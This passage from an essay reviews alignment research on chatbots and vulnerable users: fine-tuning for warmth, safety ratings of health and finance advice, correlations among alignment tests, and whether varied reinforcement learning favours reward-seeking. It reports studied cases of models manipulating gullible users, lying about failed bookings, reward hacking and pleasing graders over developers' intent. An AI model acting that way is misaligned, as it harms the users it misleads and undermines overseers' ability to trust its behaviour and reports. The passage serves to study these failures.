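Fine-tuning itself was not the cause. The researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations with replies rewritten in a cold, direct style, and these versions did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models also scored about the same as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, though the smallest lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They refused harmful requests about as often as before, so a company that relied on these tests would have missed the problem.

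But plain questions from widely used benchmarks were enough to find the fault. They revealed 7.4 of the 11.9 points, or more than 60% of the extra errors that sad users encountered. Sadness made an existing fault worse, which is the effect that advocates of stress testing expect atypical users to have. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, by contrast, most users never encountered the fault.

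### The same advice for people with more to lose

A chatbot can also put vulnerable users at greater risk without treating them differently. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro questions about health and personal finance. The questions were based on Reddit posts and contained no information about the person asking. Another model, OpenAI's o3, then rated each answer's safety on a seven-point scale, first for a generic user and then for users with particular profiles.

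Without a profile, the answers scored about 5, which means "safe". For people with low vulnerability, they scored 5 to 6. For highly vulnerable people, the same answers scored about 3, or "somewhat unsafe", for all three models and both subjects. For moderately vulnerable people, scores for health advice dropped to about 4, while those for financial advice stayed close to the original.

The difference comes from what could happen if someone follows the advice. For example, using all your savings to pay off a credit card may be sensible for someone with a steady salary and dangerous for someone who will need that money for insulin next week. The chatbot gives both people the same general advice without knowing their circumstances.

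The two problems need different remedies. A therapy chatbot that stopped responding to signs of gullibility could no longer target gullible users, but a financial chatbot may have to respond to signs of vulnerability, or ask about them, to give safe advice. A test that only checks whether vulnerable users get the same answers as everyone else would therefore fail some safe chatbots and pass some unsafe ones.

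Kempermann and colleagues also tested whether users could solve the problem by saying more about themselves. They added one, three or five facts from each profile to the question. With more facts, the score for highly vulnerable users rose from about 3 to almost 4, but remained about a point below the score without a profile. The results were similar whether the researchers chose the facts that professionals considered most relevant or those that users said they were most likely to mention. On average, the two lists shared 4.5 of their top five facts for health questions and 3.75 for financial ones.

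The size of the drop is uncertain because the researchers did not check o3's ratings against experts' judgements. They describe the study as exploratory, and it used only three profiles for each level of vulnerability in each of eight topics. Professionals recruited online invented the profiles, following instructions to combine several risks in the most vulnerable ones. An AI judge might lower its rating because a profile sounds alarming, even if the advice would do that person little harm. The pattern held across three chatbots and two subjects, but o3 rated them all, so the consistency doesn't rule out bias in its ratings.

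The AI judge used by Williams and colleagues did not classify encouragement to overeat or overspend as harmful unless it had evidence that the user was gullible. A test with vulnerable users can therefore miss some of the harm if the judge receives only the conversation.

### Whether good behaviour carries over

The alignment claim also requires that good behaviour with vulnerable users predict good behaviour in other situations. Some of the most relevant evidence comes from *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026), which compares OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5 on a large set of alignment tests. The tests cover sycophancy, factual accuracy, deception, and reward hacking (getting a high score through a loophole instead of doing the task).

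Across models, the average rank correlation between two tests was 0.107. This is more than chance would produce, since randomly shuffled scores gave averages between about −0.02 and 0.03, but it means that a model's rank on one test explains only about 1% of the variation in its rank on another. If tests with vulnerable users are typical of this set, a good result on one of them is weak evidence about deception or reward hacking. Ruan found that scores on ordinary tests of language models' ability are much more closely related.

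Individual correlations vary widely around the average. OpenAI's researchers wrote a new test that covers seven traits, including truthfulness, fairness and caution about serious risks, in realistic conversations. Its average correlation with the other tests was 0.25, but its correlation with DeceptionBench was 0.84. A test that covers many situations may therefore be more informative than a typical alignment test. But 0.84 is one of the highest of many correlations, so luck probably inflated it.

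Their training experiment gives stronger evidence of a link between different kinds of good behaviour. The researchers trained two models with the same amount of computation, but for one they replaced 5% of the usual training data with difficult conversations that rewarded beneficial traits. This model did better on 44 of 53 independent tests and significantly worse on three. Its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher.

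The improvements also carried over to other subjects. A model whose added conversations were all about health improved on 17 tests unrelated to health, including tests of deception and of reward hacking in code. When the researchers instead left out all health and science conversations, the model still improved across ten health and mental-health tests. This second result is especially relevant to vulnerable users, because the model seems to have become better at helping people with mental-health problems without training on conversations about those problems.

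These results are compatible with the low correlation between tests, because the two trained models differed only in 5% of their data, while released models differ in many ways at once. A developer could use a mental-health test to help judge whether a change in training had a broad effect, even if the test was a poor guide to choosing between released models.

The effect may also depend heavily on the model. Samyani and Jozdien (2026) attempted a replication in *Beneficial Trait RL*. They obtained the main results with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, but found much weaker effects with two newer models. They suspect that their synthetic training data was not good enough to improve these models, which also had less room to improve.

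Bad behaviour can also spread from one subject to another. Williams and colleagues found that a chatbot trained to advise on risky choices, which learned to play down the dangers, also lied consistently about failed bookings. Bad conduct on one subject can therefore be a warning about others. But the therapy chatbot trained with 2% easily swayed users still treated everyone else properly. Testers need to vary both the subject and the kind of user, because harm can apparently spread across subjects in some models and stay confined to one kind of user in others.

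### When varied training favours pleasing the grader

Training on more varied users seems a natural way to make good behaviour general. Persona Policies reports encouraging results from this approach with customer-service agents. But variety could also favour reward-seeking, an unwanted general strategy in which a model infers what its grader will reward and does that, regardless of what its developers or users intended.

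Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework to explain why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking. The blog post *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out very unlikely.

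A simple calculation illustrates the argument. Suppose a model starts out 1,000 times as likely to use a strategy specific to the task as to seek reward. Training lasts 20 rounds, divided equally between the kinds of task, and each round doubles the weight of any strategy that succeeds. Reward-seeking succeeds in every round, while a task-specific strategy succeeds only in the rounds devoted to its own task:

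| Kinds of task | Growth of each task-specific strategy | Growth of reward-seeking | Final odds of reward-seeking against a task-specific strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2²⁰ | 2²⁰ | 1 to 1,000 |
| 2 | 2¹⁰ | 2²⁰ | about 1 to 1 |
| 4 | 2⁵ | 2²⁰ | about 33 to 1 |

The calculation unrealistically assumes that nothing learned from one task helps with another. It also applies to good habits that succeed everywhere, so it doesn't show that variety is bad. If every grader rewarded asking about a user's circumstances before giving advice, varied training would strengthen that habit too. Which general strategy comes to dominate depends partly on how likely each was at the start and partly on whether the graders reward it consistently.

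Evidence that reinforcement learning increases reward-seeking is mixed. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used synthetic documents to teach versions of a model from different stages of training that its grader and another authority, such as its users, preferred different things. They then tested whose preference the model followed. Apollo Research, which carried out the study with OpenAI, concludes that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking as training progresses. But vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate the effect with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. Both studies compared less training with more, not narrow training with varied training, so neither tests the prediction about variety.

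The argument suggests that, for atypical users, who grades the conversations matters as much as who takes part in them. Suppose a company adds many unusual users to its training and rewards the model for their satisfaction. If some of them reward flattery and others reward candour, the strategy that works with everyone is to work out what each user wants to hear. The therapy chatbot learned a simple version of that strategy from its users' ratings. In OpenAI's experiment, each conversation came with written criteria for a good reply, such as retracting a medical claim that the model could not verify. Telling users what they wanted to hear was therefore a much less reliable way to earn a reward.
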